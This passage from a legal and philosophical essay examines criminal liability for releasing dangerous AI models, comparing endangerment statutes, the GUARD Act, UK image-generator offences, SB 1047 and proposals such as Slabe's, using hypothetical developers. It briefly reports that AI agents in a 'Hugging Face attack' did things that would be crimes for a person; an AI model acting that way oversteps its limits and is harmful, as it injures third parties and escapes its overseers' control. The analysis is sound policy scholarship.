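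That definition would help a prosecutor when harm is slow to appear, since cancer can take decades. It is less useful as a precedent for cases where nobody has been hurt, because the court stressed that the employees had suffered serious injuries. The court wrote as if all three had, although the evidence about the third was uncertain.

Protex also complained that inspectors had taken soil samples in 1984 and 1985 and never sent it the results, although the law required them to. The court did not accept this as a defence. An AI developer that knew about a danger through its own tests would presumably also fail if it argued that a government institute had not shared its findings.

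To copy this crime for AI, Congress would need a rule for the developer to break, and the crime's scope would depend on that rule. Suppose a statute required companies to test medical chatbots for lethal advice. Birch would break the rule by skipping the test, but it might not know of the danger. If it ran the test, read the results and released the chatbot anyway, it would know of the danger but would have obeyed the rule. The crime would cover that release only if the rule also forbade releasing a chatbot that had failed the test.

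### False safety information about self-driving cars

Section 24 of the United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence for companies to give the Secretary of State false or misleading information that is relevant to safety, or to fail to provide safety-relevant information when the law requires it. The offence applies to companies that are authorised to put self-driving vehicles on the road or to run them without a driver, and to companies seeking that authorisation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

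The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any vehicle was dangerous or that the company had a guilty mind. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect "a reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. A company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A separate part of the section applies to anyone who destroys, suppresses or alters the information, but only if they intended to keep accurate information from the government.

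Section 25 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates an aggravated offence, with a higher maximum sentence, for cases where someone is killed or seriously injured. The missing information must be something that would have revealed a "heightened risk" of a particular kind of dangerous incident. This requirement links the lie to the accident, and the prosecutor apparently does not have to prove that an honest report would have prevented it.

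Neither section was in force in August 2024. The government said in 2025 that it planned to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

Suppose a similar law covered medical chatbots, and both Alder and Birch left the fatal drug combination out of their reports to the regulator. Both would be guilty as soon as they filed, and Alder could face the heavier charge once its users had died. The evidence would be simple, because a prosecutor could compare the report with the internal test results. But if both companies had reported the fault honestly and then released their chatbots, neither would have committed this offence. An honest report would at least give the regulator a chance to stop the release, if it had the legal power.

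California and New York have passed transparency laws for the largest AI developers, but those states rely on civil fines to enforce them.

### Chatbots and children in the GUARD Act

The American bill closest to reckless endangerment is the GUARD Act (*Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*), which concerns children. Senator Josh Hawley and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced it in the U.S. Senate in October 2025. Most of the bill covers age checks and warnings, but it would also add two crimes to the federal criminal code.

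The first crime in the original bill was designing, developing or making available a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk of soliciting, encouraging, or inducing minors" to engage in sexually explicit conduct or to make sexual images. The second covered the same conduct and states of mind, but for a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. Only the sexual offence mentioned risk. Each crime carried a maximum fine of $100,000 per offence and no prison sentence.

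The original sexual offence is easier to commit than the crime in section 211.2. The risk doesn't have to be substantial, and the chatbot need never have spoken to a child. Its literal wording could cover almost every general-purpose chatbot, because a developer can rarely rule out such a conversation. A court would probably require a risk well above the ordinary, but the bill did not specify how far above.

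The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a different text on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The version it sent to the full U.S. Senate omits the words "poses a risk". The first offence applies to people who make a chatbot publicly available, knowing or recklessly disregarding that it "engages minors in" sexually explicit conduct or supplies them with certain sexual material. The second covers a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to commit suicide, self-injury, imminent violence or homicide. The committee also removed designing and developing from the conduct covered, and raised the maximum fine to $250,000 per offence. As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have become law.

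The committee's text does not make clear whether a prosecutor could act before any child had used the chatbot. The present tense suggests that the chatbot must already be doing these things. A prosecutor could answer that the present tense can also describe a habit, as in "this dog bites", and that a company's tests can reveal a chatbot's habits before release. That reading would be fairly natural if the chatbot had sexual conversations with simulated 13-year-olds in one out of five test sessions. Even on the stricter reading, the prosecutor would not have to prove that a conversation had harmed the child.

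Two other bills kept the original wording. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026), in a text dated two days before the committee's vote, still refers to a chatbot that "poses a risk" and keeps the $100,000 fine. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2032* (2026) copies the offence.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, complains in *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* that the offence criminalises "design choices that create the possibility of harm, not the harm itself". This is true of the sexual offence in the original and House texts. But drunk driving laws also criminalise conduct that creates the possibility of harm, so the better objection is that the bill set no minimum level of risk. The committee's text partly addresses this objection by requiring a particular kind of behaviour from the chatbot.

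EFF, a digital rights group, has criticised the revised version. It expects the larger fines to lead small developers to block young users entirely or remove conversational features. This is plausible for a small company, which might not survive a single conviction. For Anthropic, a $250,000 fine is about two minutes of revenue. The effect on large companies depends on whether "per offense" means one fine for the release or one for every conversation, which the text does not specify.

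The GUARD Act would probably not help a prosecutor against Birch or Cedar. Birch's chatbot recommends a fatal mixture by mistake and does not urge children to kill themselves. Cedar's danger comes from a stranger's attack. Cedar could also argue that a file of weights is not a chatbot, because the bill defines a chatbot as a service or software application that accepts questions and produces answers.

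### Image generators in the United Kingdom

British legislators have gone furthest in making it a crime to supply a dangerous AI tool. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, created two offences for software that makes sexual images.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt "a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Ministers had not brought this section into force by July 2026.

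The software's creator can be guilty even if no one has used it to make an image. The legislature presumes the danger, as it does with drunk driving, so a prosecutor does not need to find a victim or estimate how many people would have used the program. The definition of "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so it covers both open weights and hosted models. It also avoids the argument lawyers could have in Maryland about whether a model is a product.

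A person charged with possessing or supplying the software has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. A person charged with making it has no such defence. The operator of a website that stores users' files is not liable if it did not know that one of them was an image generator and removes it promptly after finding out. A director who consents to the company's offence is personally guilty.

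A ban on possession could also stop researchers from checking whether a model can make these images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power for ministers to let suitable organisations possess image generators for testing. Any law that banned models with a listed capability would need a similar power, because evaluators could otherwise break the law by testing for that capability.

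Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, covers software that makes fake but realistic intimate images of people. A person commits an offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing for use as a generator of such images, if "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would consider that they were doing so. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

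The reasonable-person test deals with a problem that the Scottish shopkeeper cases left open. A general image model, like a tin of glue, has many uses, and its developer will say it was made for the lawful ones. The test lets a court judge the model's purpose from its advertising, training data and instructions, with much less weight given to the developer's private hopes.

A defendant can also avoid conviction by proving they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make images without the subject's consent. On a hosted service, these steps might include filters and a ban on uploading photographs of strangers. With open weights, users can remove the filters, so the developer would have to point to a safeguard that is harder to undo, such as leaving nude pictures out of the training data.

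Suppose Cedar publishes an image model and advertises that it can undress the people in any photograph. Cedar could be guilty on the day of release, even if nobody downloads the model. If Cedar instead publishes an ordinary image model and a stranger later retrains it to do this, Cedar probably has a good defence, because the stranger adapted the model.

The two offences also apply to British companies that act abroad, so a London developer could not avoid them by uploading the file in another country. They apply less clearly to a company in California, but a prosecutor might argue that supplying the software to people in England is an act in England.

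Parliament could apply the same method to other dangers, for example by banning models made or adapted for designing chemical weapons. Such an offence would cover somebody who retrained Cedar's weights to help poisoners. It probably wouldn't cover Cedar, because its model is general-purpose and the ability to design weapons is unwanted. To cover Cedar, Parliament would have to ban models for what they can do, whatever their makers intended, and then decide how much help with a chemical weapon is too much.

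### The failed bills in Canada and California

In 2022, Canada's government proposed an offence covering AI systems in general. Section 39 of its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have applied to anyone who, without lawful excuse, made an AI system available while knowing that its use was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial damage to property. Recklessness about this would also have been enough, but the offence would have required that the system's use actually cause such harm or damage.

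Section 39 would therefore have covered Alder but not Birch. Cedar's managers would also have avoided liability, even after an attack, because they thought the chance of one was only 1 in 2,000, which is not "likely". A company could have faced a fine of C$25 million or 5 per cent of its global revenue, whichever was greater, and an individual could have faced just under five years in prison.

The bill treated risk without harm as a less serious offence, with a lower maximum fine. Section 30 would have made it an offence, even if nobody was hurt, to break the bill's regulatory duties, which included assessing and reducing the risks of "high-impact" systems. A company could have defended itself by showing due diligence. Birch might have committed this offence if its chatbot had counted as high-impact. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued.

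California's SB 1047 would have come closer to prohibiting Cedar's release. It would have barred developers from making available a model that cost more than $100 million to train if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

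The prohibition in SB 1047 did not require anyone to have been hurt, although some people read the bill as imposing liability only after a catastrophe. It also did not require the developer to know about the risk. The definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the prohibition took marginal risk into account. Cedar could have used this exception if its model had only repeated what was in public libraries, but not if the model corrected a chemist's mistakes in a way no available book could.

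These rules were civil, so the attorney general would have had to prove the case only on the balance of probabilities, and nobody would have gone to prison over a release. The largest penalty for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that cost was $200 million, Cedar could have paid up to $20 million.

But this penalty was available only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Cedar would have argued that an attack that might come in two years was not imminent. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction to stop a planned release, but an injunction would have been of little use once people had downloaded the weights.

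### Proposals from outside government

The Hugging Face attack prompted a proposal for a new corporate crime. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, points out that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed several crimes, but an AI is not a legal person and has no guilty mind that a court could attribute to the company.

Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former policy adviser in Australia, would base the new crime on a 2023 British law under which a large organisation can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud by someone acting for it. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions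 and exercised due diligence.

This would work well for companies in which no single person knows everything. The prosecutor would not need to find out what Birch's tester, analyst and executive each knew, because the trial would be about the company's safeguards. Slabe describes the result as in substance a negligence offence in which the defendant must prove its innocence.

Slabe considers a simpler solution from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an AI under a company's control much like an employee, so that its conduct counts as the company's. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its precautions were. A court would also have to infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, and that pattern may be hard to establish.

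The main weakness of Slabe's proposed crime is that it requires harm. It would not punish a near miss, although Slabe asks how many near misses the public will tolerate. It would not cover Birch, and it would cover Cedar only if an attack took place. Even the Hugging Face attack might not qualify, since Slabe accepts that the damage was contained. A legislature could fix this by requiring only a serious risk of harm. The offence would then look much like section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, which already makes employers prove that they did everything reasonably practicable.

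Some German criminal lawyers have proposed an offence of putting dangerous AI on the market. It could treat harm the way section 323a of the German Criminal Code treats a crime committed by someone too drunk to be held responsible for it. Under that section, the person can be punished for getting extremely drunk, but only if they then commit such a crime. The prosecutor does not have to prove that they foresaw the crime.

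On that model, a developer's fault would lie in marketing a dangerous system, but a prosecutor could bring a charge only after the system had hurt somebody. The developer could not object that the particular accident was unforeseeable. This would make Alder easier to convict, but Birch, who was equally at fault, could still not be convicted. If the legislature dropped the requirement that somebody be hurt, it would have an ordinary endangerment offence, and the prosecutor would have to prove the danger without an accident as evidence.

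The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the most powerful AI systems to get a permit from a new federal agency. The bill included both criminal and civil penalties. Because the agency would have judged the danger before release, a prosecutor charging a company that had no permit would not have had to prove that its system could kill anyone. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the bill.

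Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a somewhat similar measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would ban developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they had taken part in a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. But a developer that took part could still release a model that did badly in the tests.

As of early December 2026, no bill in Congress appears to make it a crime just to release a dangerous frontier model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Slabe discusses, would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits.

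### Which wording makes danger easier to prove?

| Measure | Conduct | Danger or harm required | Fault | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US knowing endangerment | Handling hazardous waste in breach of the rules | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Knowledge of the danger | 15 years and $250,000; $1 million for an organisation | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, sections 24 and 25 | Giving false safety information or withholding it | None; death or serious injury for the aggravated offence | None for the basic offence, but due diligence is a defence | 5 years; more for the aggravated offence | Not in force in August 2024; full scheme planned for 2027 |
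| GUARD Act, original sexual offence | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot | A risk that it solicits minors sexually | Knowledge or reckless disregard | $100,000 per offence | Replaced in the Senate committee; kept in the House text |
| GUARD Act, committee text | Making a chatbot publicly available | The chatbot engages minors sexually, or solicits them to harm themselves or others | Knowledge or reckless disregard | $250,000 per offence | Approved by the committee in April 2026; apparently not law |
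| UK child abuse image generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying one | None | Lack of knowledge or suspicion is a defence to possession and supply | 5 years | Enacted; not in force in July 2026 |
| UK intimate image generators | Making, adapting or supplying one | None | Reasonable-person test; taking all reasonable steps is a defence | 3 years | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Canada, section 39 | Making an AI system available | Serious harm or substantial damage must occur | Knowledge or recklessness that it is likely | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue; just under 5 years for an individual | Lapsed in January 2025 |
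| California, SB 1047 | Releasing a very expensive model | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Civil: 10% of training compute cost, or 30% for a repeat | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Slabe's proposal | Developing and deploying an AI system | Harm above a threshold | Company must prove reasonable precautions | Not specified | Proposed in August 2026 |

A law that bans a listed capability would remove the hardest question in Cedar's case, which is how likely an attack is. Under section 211.2, the jury has to estimate the chance of each step between the release and a death. If a statute banned the release of any model that a specified test showed could help with nerve agents, the prosecutor would need only the test result. The legislature would have to choose the test carefully and keep it up to date. The statute would also need an exception like the one in SB 1047, or it would punish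 companies for releasing models that gave criminals nothing new.

A specific duty helps most with vagueness, because it can give the jury an official limit, like the one for mercury vapour in the thermometer factory case. If a regulator set a maximum error rate, Birch's managers would know whether they were complying, and a prosecutor could prove a breach from their own test report. A duty only to test or report helps much less, because a company can fulfil it and still release the model.

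A permit requirement would be the easiest to enforce in court, since the prosecutor would only have to show that the company released the model without a permit. Experts would still disagree about the danger, but they would do so before an agency, which can order more tests and does not need to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. However, a company with a permit would usually be safe from this charge even if the agency was wrong to grant it. The law would also need an offence like the one in section 24 of the Automated Vehicles Act, for companies that got their permits by lying. In the United States, Cedar would also raise the First Amendment objection to licensing.

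Of these approaches, only a general danger test, like the one in section 211.2 or SB 1047, can cover a danger the legislature did not foresee. This is a considerable advantage, because new models sometimes have abilities that surprise even their developers. But under such a test, the prosecutor still faces every problem of proof that the other approaches remove.

A legislature can also combine them, as Congress did for hazardous waste. Releasing a frontier model without a permit could be a minor offence, and doing so while knowing the model put people in danger could be a serious one. Jurors who could not agree about Cedar's 1 in 2,000 risk could still convict it of the minor offence. The serious offence would cover Cedar only if the legislature left out "imminent" and stated that a small chance of very many deaths counts as a danger.

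## Is it fair to punish a developer when nobody was hurt?

A legislature that made releases like Cedar's a crime would be sending people to prison over an attack that will probably never happen. Whether that is fair depends partly on an old philosophical dispute about luck.

### The argument from luck

Alder and Birch made the same choice, and three of Alder's users died only because of what they happened to ask. The argument for punishing Birch as well goes like this:

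1. How much blame people deserve depends on what they control.
2. Once a company has released a model, luck partly decides whether anyone is hurt.
3. The managers of Alder and Birch did the same thing, knowing the same facts.
4. They therefore deserve the same blame, and if Alder's managers deserve punishment, so do Birch's.

The claim about control is the controversial one. Philosophers call it moral luck when a person's blame seems to depend on something outside their control. If luck could never affect blame, almost nobody would deserve blame, since people don't control their upbringing or whether an AI company offers them a job.

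The argument needs only a narrower claim, about luck that comes after the act. The philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), accepts that luck can make one person worse than another, for example when two people are equally corruptible but act differently because only one of them meets temptation. Luck that comes after the act, as Birch's did, changes neither what people are like nor what they did.

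Even so, the argument shows only that the two companies deserve equal treatment. Someone who thinks Alder's managers made a forgivable mistake could conclude that nobody at either company should go to prison.

### A punishment that depends on luck

Lewis imagines two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with the same malice and effort. Dee hits and Dum misses, and the courts punish Dee far more heavily. The usual justifications for this don't satisfy Lewis. A heavier penalty for success can't deter success separately from the attempt, because people who try to kill don't also choose whether they succeed. Success is only weak evidence that an attempt was determined and dangerous, because luck also affects whether a shot hits. Similarly, the three deaths in the Alder case suggest that the chatbot's fault was common, but the company's test results are a much better guide to how common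 it was.

Lewis then offers his own justification. He imagines courts that sentence every attempted murderer to a lottery. A man who exposed his victim to an 80 per cent risk of death would draw from ten straws, eight of them short, and would die if he drew a short one. Everyone who imposed the same risk would face the same odds, so in one sense they would all receive the same punishment.

He changes this lottery one step at a time. An official could draw the straws before the trial. The winners could serve a short prison sentence, so that the public would still take their trials seriously. Instead of drawing straws, the official could re-enact the crime with a volunteer as the victim, and the offender would lose if the volunteer died. Finally, the court could treat the original crime as the re-enactment. The offender would then die if his victim had died, and would otherwise serve the short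 sentence.

That is how the law already treats Dee and Dum. Lewis thinks none of the steps affects the justice of the scheme, and therefore that the present practice is exactly as just as the lottery with straws. He suspects that the lottery is unjust but admits he cannot explain why.

On this account, American law already punishes Alder and Birch alike in states where reckless endangerment is a crime. Each company faces a certain small penalty and some chance of a large one, which Alder happened to receive. In California, which has no general endangerment offence, Birch would face no criminal penalty. The lottery also gives Cedar very favorable odds. With a 1 in 2,000 chance of an attack, its managers could expect to publish 2,000 such models for each one that exposed them to the heavy penalty.

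In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that an offender deserves no more punishment if somebody dies than if nobody does. In their view, the wrong lies in choosing to impose a risk on others without a good enough reason, judged by the risks and reasons the person was aware of. They would therefore give the managers of Alder and Birch the same sentence.

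Alexander and Ferzan think people become culpable when they release a risk they believe they can no longer control. Publishing open weights is an unusually clear example.

Their view has the same awkward consequence that Robinson found in the Code. It makes managers who release a harmless model that they believe to be lethal as culpable as managers whose model really is lethal.

### Does it matter that people died?

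Many people feel that Alder's managers did something worse than Birch's, because they caused three deaths. Lewis suggests a way to express this, although he doesn't think it justifies a heavier sentence. Dee violated his victim's right not to be harmed as well as the right not to be endangered, while Dum violated only the second. Similarly, Alder's managers, unlike Birch's, have three families to answer to.

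But this argument only supports punishing Alder more. It doesn't justify letting Birch off, because Birch still violated its users' right not to be endangered. Someone who thinks results matter can therefore support an endangerment offence, provided its penalty is lower than the penalty for killing.

The law professor Michael Cahill's argument in *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and the Design of Criminal Law* (2007) is compatible with this position. Almost all American courts refuse to recognise a crime of attempted reckless homicide; Colorado is the clear exception. Cahill finds the theoretical objections to such a crime mostly unpersuasive, and points out that reckless endangerment laws already punish nearly the same conduct. He places Alexander and Ferzan among the scholars who would abolish the distinction between attempts and completed crimes, but his own argument doesn't require a reckless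 person who kills nobody to be as liable as one who kills.

An example in Cahill's notes is close to Birch's case. A grossly negligent pharmacist makes up a prescription wrongly, and somebody happens to discover the mistake before it does any damage. Donald Stuart, who invented the example, saw every reason to convict the pharmacist of attempted manslaughter. Birch's managers are more to blame than the pharmacist, because they had read about the mistake and sold the product anyway.

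Punishing Birch less than Alder seems the most defensible result, since it doesn't require deciding whether luck can affect blame. It leaves open how much less Birch should be punished, so Vermont's one-year maximum and Victoria's ten-year maximum are both compatible with it.

### Is being exposed to a risk a harm?

Some people would object to any punishment for Birch because they think the state should punish only conduct that harms others. This objection fails if exposure to a risk is itself a harm, because Birch would then have harmed thousands of people.

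The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that exposure to risk is itself a harm, separate from any injury that follows. Someone might believe this by analogy with a lottery ticket, which is worth money before the draw even if it later loses. A thief who steals the ticket has taken something of value. Similarly, a company that reduces a user's chance of surviving the week has arguably taken something valuable, even if the user survives.

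The main objection is that a past risk seems to leave a person no worse off if they never learn of it. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, without his noticing. Rowe finds it plausible that Beth wronged Adam, but treats whether she harmed him as a further question. It is hard to say what the harm would be, since Adam's body, plans and mood are just as they would have been if she had stayed at home. Someone whose lottery ticket is stolen, by contrast, loses something they could have sold. Most of Birch's users are like Adam, because they got sensible answers and went on with their day.

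The philosopher Stephen Perry has a more abstract objection, according to an essay in *LEX LOCI 2013* (2013). If earlier causes determine everything that happens, somebody with complete information could have predicted that Beth's car would miss Adam. Beth would then not have reduced his chance of survival, and the "risk" would only reflect what people didn't know. Finkelstein replies that this matters only if physical injuries and similar outcomes are the only harms that deserve compensation. Finkelstein may be right, but the reply doesn't identify anything Adam lost.

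Other scholars have rejected the idea that risk is a harm. Scheuerman's *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* (2024) considers lawsuits by people who have not yet been injured, including suits over products whose defects have never shown up, and concludes that risk alone does not set back anyone's interests. Adler's *Risk, Death and Harm* (2003) argues that imposing risk in the statistical sense (how often harm occurs) should not be a crime if criminal liability requires harm. Birch's risk of one bad answer in a million conversations is statistical in this sense, but Cedar's 1 in 2,000 only measures how strongly its managers expect an attack, because nobody has published 2,000 such models and counted the attacks.

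The objectors seem to be right about harm, but criminal liability doesn't depend on Finkelstein's view. Courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement for civil claims such as negligence, as Adar and Perry note in *Negligence Without Harm* (2023). But a prosecutor isn't seeking compensation for Birch's users, so the prosecutor doesn't have to show that they suffered a loss. It is enough that Birch risked their lives without any right to do so.

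### Which risks may the state punish?

The state still needs limits on punishing people for creating risk, because almost everything people do puts somebody at a small risk. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a test that, much like Robinson's sliding scale, weighs the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the value of the conduct.

Cedar's release has a small chance of causing a very grave harm, so the result of Feinberg's test depends largely on the value of publishing the weights. If Cedar could have offered the same model as a hosted service, only the additional benefits of openness count. Suppose clinics without reliable internet would use the open model to save 20 lives that the hosted version could not. A legislator who simply counted lives would allow the release, because the lives saved would outnumber the five expected deaths from an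 attack. If the open model would save only one extra life, the same legislator would ban it.

In *Criminalizing Endangerment* (2005), the British legal philosopher Antony Duff distinguishes attacks, which aim at harm, from endangerments, which risk it as a side effect. An attack shows hostility to its victims, while culpable endangerment shows indifference to them. Dum's action has failed if he misses, whereas Birch's managers are relieved if nobody dies from their chatbot. This difference is a good reason to punish Birch's managers less than Dum, even if they created equal risks.

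The danger from Cedar's release is also indirect. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, call a harm direct if it would follow without further human actions or unforeseeable events. Their example of an indirect danger is someone leaving a gun and ammunition in a car, where a thief might find them and shoot somebody. They think it plausible that citizens bear some responsibility when they make it easier for others to do harm. But people disagree about how far this responsibility extends, and a law that only told gun owners to take reasonable care would give them little guidance.

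Duff and Marshall therefore suggest starting with regulation. The state can make detailed rules about who may own a gun and how to store it, if the rules would prevent harm efficiently. Breaking such a rule is then a wrong in itself, because citizens ought to obey reasonable rules that serve a purpose they should share. The state has a good reason to make the breach a crime, though it may decide that a civil penalty would work better. In Cedar's case, the state would make a rule about publishing weights and charge Cedar with breaking it. Without a rule, Cedar could fairly complain that nobody had told it how much responsibility it had for strangers.

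In *Overcriminalization* (2008), the legal philosopher Douglas Husak sets out several constraints on criminal laws meant to prevent a risk of harm. The risk must be substantial, and the law must reduce it. The state must also be entitled to punish someone who caused the harm deliberately, and the offender must be culpable with respect to that harm.

Cedar's case clearly meets the last two constraints, since mass murder is a crime and Cedar's managers knew what their model might enable. Husak's constraints don't settle whether a 1 in 2,000 risk is substantial, and a New York jury would face the same uncertainty. The requirement to reduce the risk could be a bigger obstacle, because punishing Cedar may protect nobody if Alder is about to publish an equally dangerous model from a country with no such law.

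According to Duff and Marshall, Husak also thinks such a law is justified only if more than half of the people who break it cause harm or create an unjustified risk. A ban on all models above some test score would not meet this condition if only three in ten of them were dangerous.

All these writers could accept a prosecution if Cedar's managers knew of a large, unjustified risk and broke a clear rule. They disagree about cases where someone breaks the rule without creating the risk. Suppose a statute requires a permit, and Cedar releases its model without one after careful tests have correctly shown that the model adds no danger. Alexander and Ferzan would see nothing culpable in this. Feinberg's weighing gives no reason to object to this release, though it might support the general rule. Duff and Marshall would allow a conviction. They compare people like Cedar's managers to a driver who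 knows she can drive safely above the alcohol limit but must obey it anyway. They say Husak would tolerate such convictions only reluctantly, where the law has no practical way to exempt people who really know they are safe.

Duff and Marshall have the stronger argument when it comes to AI companies. They point out that drivers tend to overestimate their own skill, and that an exemption for those who think they are safe would encourage the overconfident ones. A company that stands to earn billions from a release has a much stronger motive to believe its own reassuring tests than any driver has to believe in their own skill. Cedar could also have shown its test results to the agency and applied for the permit.

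### A small chance of killing everyone

If a model killed everybody, nobody would be left to prosecute or try its developer for manslaughter or any other result crime. The only useful law would therefore be one that applied to the risk beforehand.

Lewis's lottery also fails when the risk is that everyone dies. If that happens, the managers die too, and no court punishes them. If it doesn't, they can be punished only for taking the risk, which requires an endangerment offence.

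In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes a new international crime, postericide, for such cases. She defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". By near extinction she means that a process is under way that could quickly reduce the human population or kill everyone within a short time. A person could commit postericide by starting such a process or making it worse. McKinnon expects that only large groups such as states and multinational companies could do this, but the defendants would be individuals, as in other international trials.

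The proposal would change international criminal law considerably. McKinnon says that the law now requires intention and has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. Under Larry May's theory of crimes against humanity, the offender must also attack people because they belong to a particular group, but a danger of extinction threatens everybody. McKinnon rejects this requirement and argues that the law should protect the security on which everyone's basic rights depend.

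*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a narrower alternative, a crime of omnicide, meaning the intentional destruction of humanity. It would cover a cult that used a model to design a plague, but not a company that published the model hoping nobody would misuse it.

One objection to prosecuting developers is that experts disagree widely about the danger. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has called extinction from AI less likely than extinction from an asteroid. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. These estimates cover the risk from AI as a whole, not from any one release.

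McKinnon answers that a precise figure isn't necessary. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, under which people ought to act on a danger without knowing its exact probability if three conditions hold. The possible loss must be massive. The danger must be reasonably likely, because people understand how the harm would come about and the conditions for it are building up. And the cost of preventing it must not be excessive.

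This test suits climate change better than it suits AI. Both of McKinnon's main examples come from climate change, and scientists understand how greenhouse gases heat the planet. She lists AI among the technological dangers for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory. She also compares the crime she proposes to drunk driving, where legislators can use accident statistics to set the alcohol limit. There are no statistics on extinctions caused by AI models, so a legislature would have to set the limit for AI some other way.

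Uncertainty also makes the recklessness requirement work unfairly. Suppose two companies release the same model. One company's managers agree with LeCun and sincerely believe there is no risk, so they are not reckless. The other company's managers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction and spend heavily on safeguards before the release. Only the second group could be guilty, even though they took the danger more seriously.

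The other main objection is that the benefits of a model may be enormous. Suppose a release has a 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people, or 8,000 expected deaths. Another year of testing would remove nine-tenths of the risk, preventing 7,200 of those deaths. But if the model were released now, it would help doctors save 20,000 lives in that year. Releasing it now is therefore better on a simple count of lives. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, however, the extra year prevents 720,000 expected deaths, and releasing the model now looks indefensible.

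The two options are equal when the chance of extinction is 1 in 360,000. Neither a jury nor the experts could decide beyond reasonable doubt whether a model's risk is above or below that figure.

This calculation also leaves out the people who would have been born later. McKinnon cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. If future people count, a far smaller chance of extinction would justify waiting. McKinnon doesn't rely on Parfit's argument, because she doubts that international criminal law exists to protect the kinds of value he had in mind.

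A general endangerment charge is therefore a poor way to deal with the risk of extinction, even though no danger is graver. Duff and Marshall's approach is fairer. A legislature can decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, require outside tests and a waiting period before developers release the most powerful models, and punish managers who knowingly skip these steps.

McKinnon has doubts about her own proposal to extend international criminal law. She worries that it might weaken a system that is already fragile, and that the threat of prosecution might lead powerful people to hide what they are doing, which would make the danger worse. An AI developer could hide its conduct quite easily by using its most dangerous model only inside the company and keeping the test results secret.

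## Would prosecution make releases safer than civil remedies do?

Punishing Cedar's managers could be fair without making anyone safer. A government can also act against a dangerous release without proving a crime, for example by suing the developer or requiring outside tests, and some of these methods work earlier than a prosecution can.

### Why damages are too small

Suppose Cedar is worth $20 billion, and a court would award $10 million for each of the 10,000 deaths in the attack its weights might enable. The harm would come to $100 billion. Since the chance of an attack is 1 in 2,000, the expected harm is $50 million. But Cedar can't pay more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 million. If it could remove the danger for $30 million, it ought to do so, yet its shareholders would be better off if it didn't.

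Even the $10 million may be too high. The victims would have to trace the attack back to Cedar's model, and judges sometimes limit a company's liability when the total would be enormous (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024).

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, written while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, the law professor Gabriel Weil concludes that ordinary damages can't control risks too large to insure. If an AI system did limited damage in a way that showed it could easily have caused a catastrophe, he would have courts make the developer pay punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

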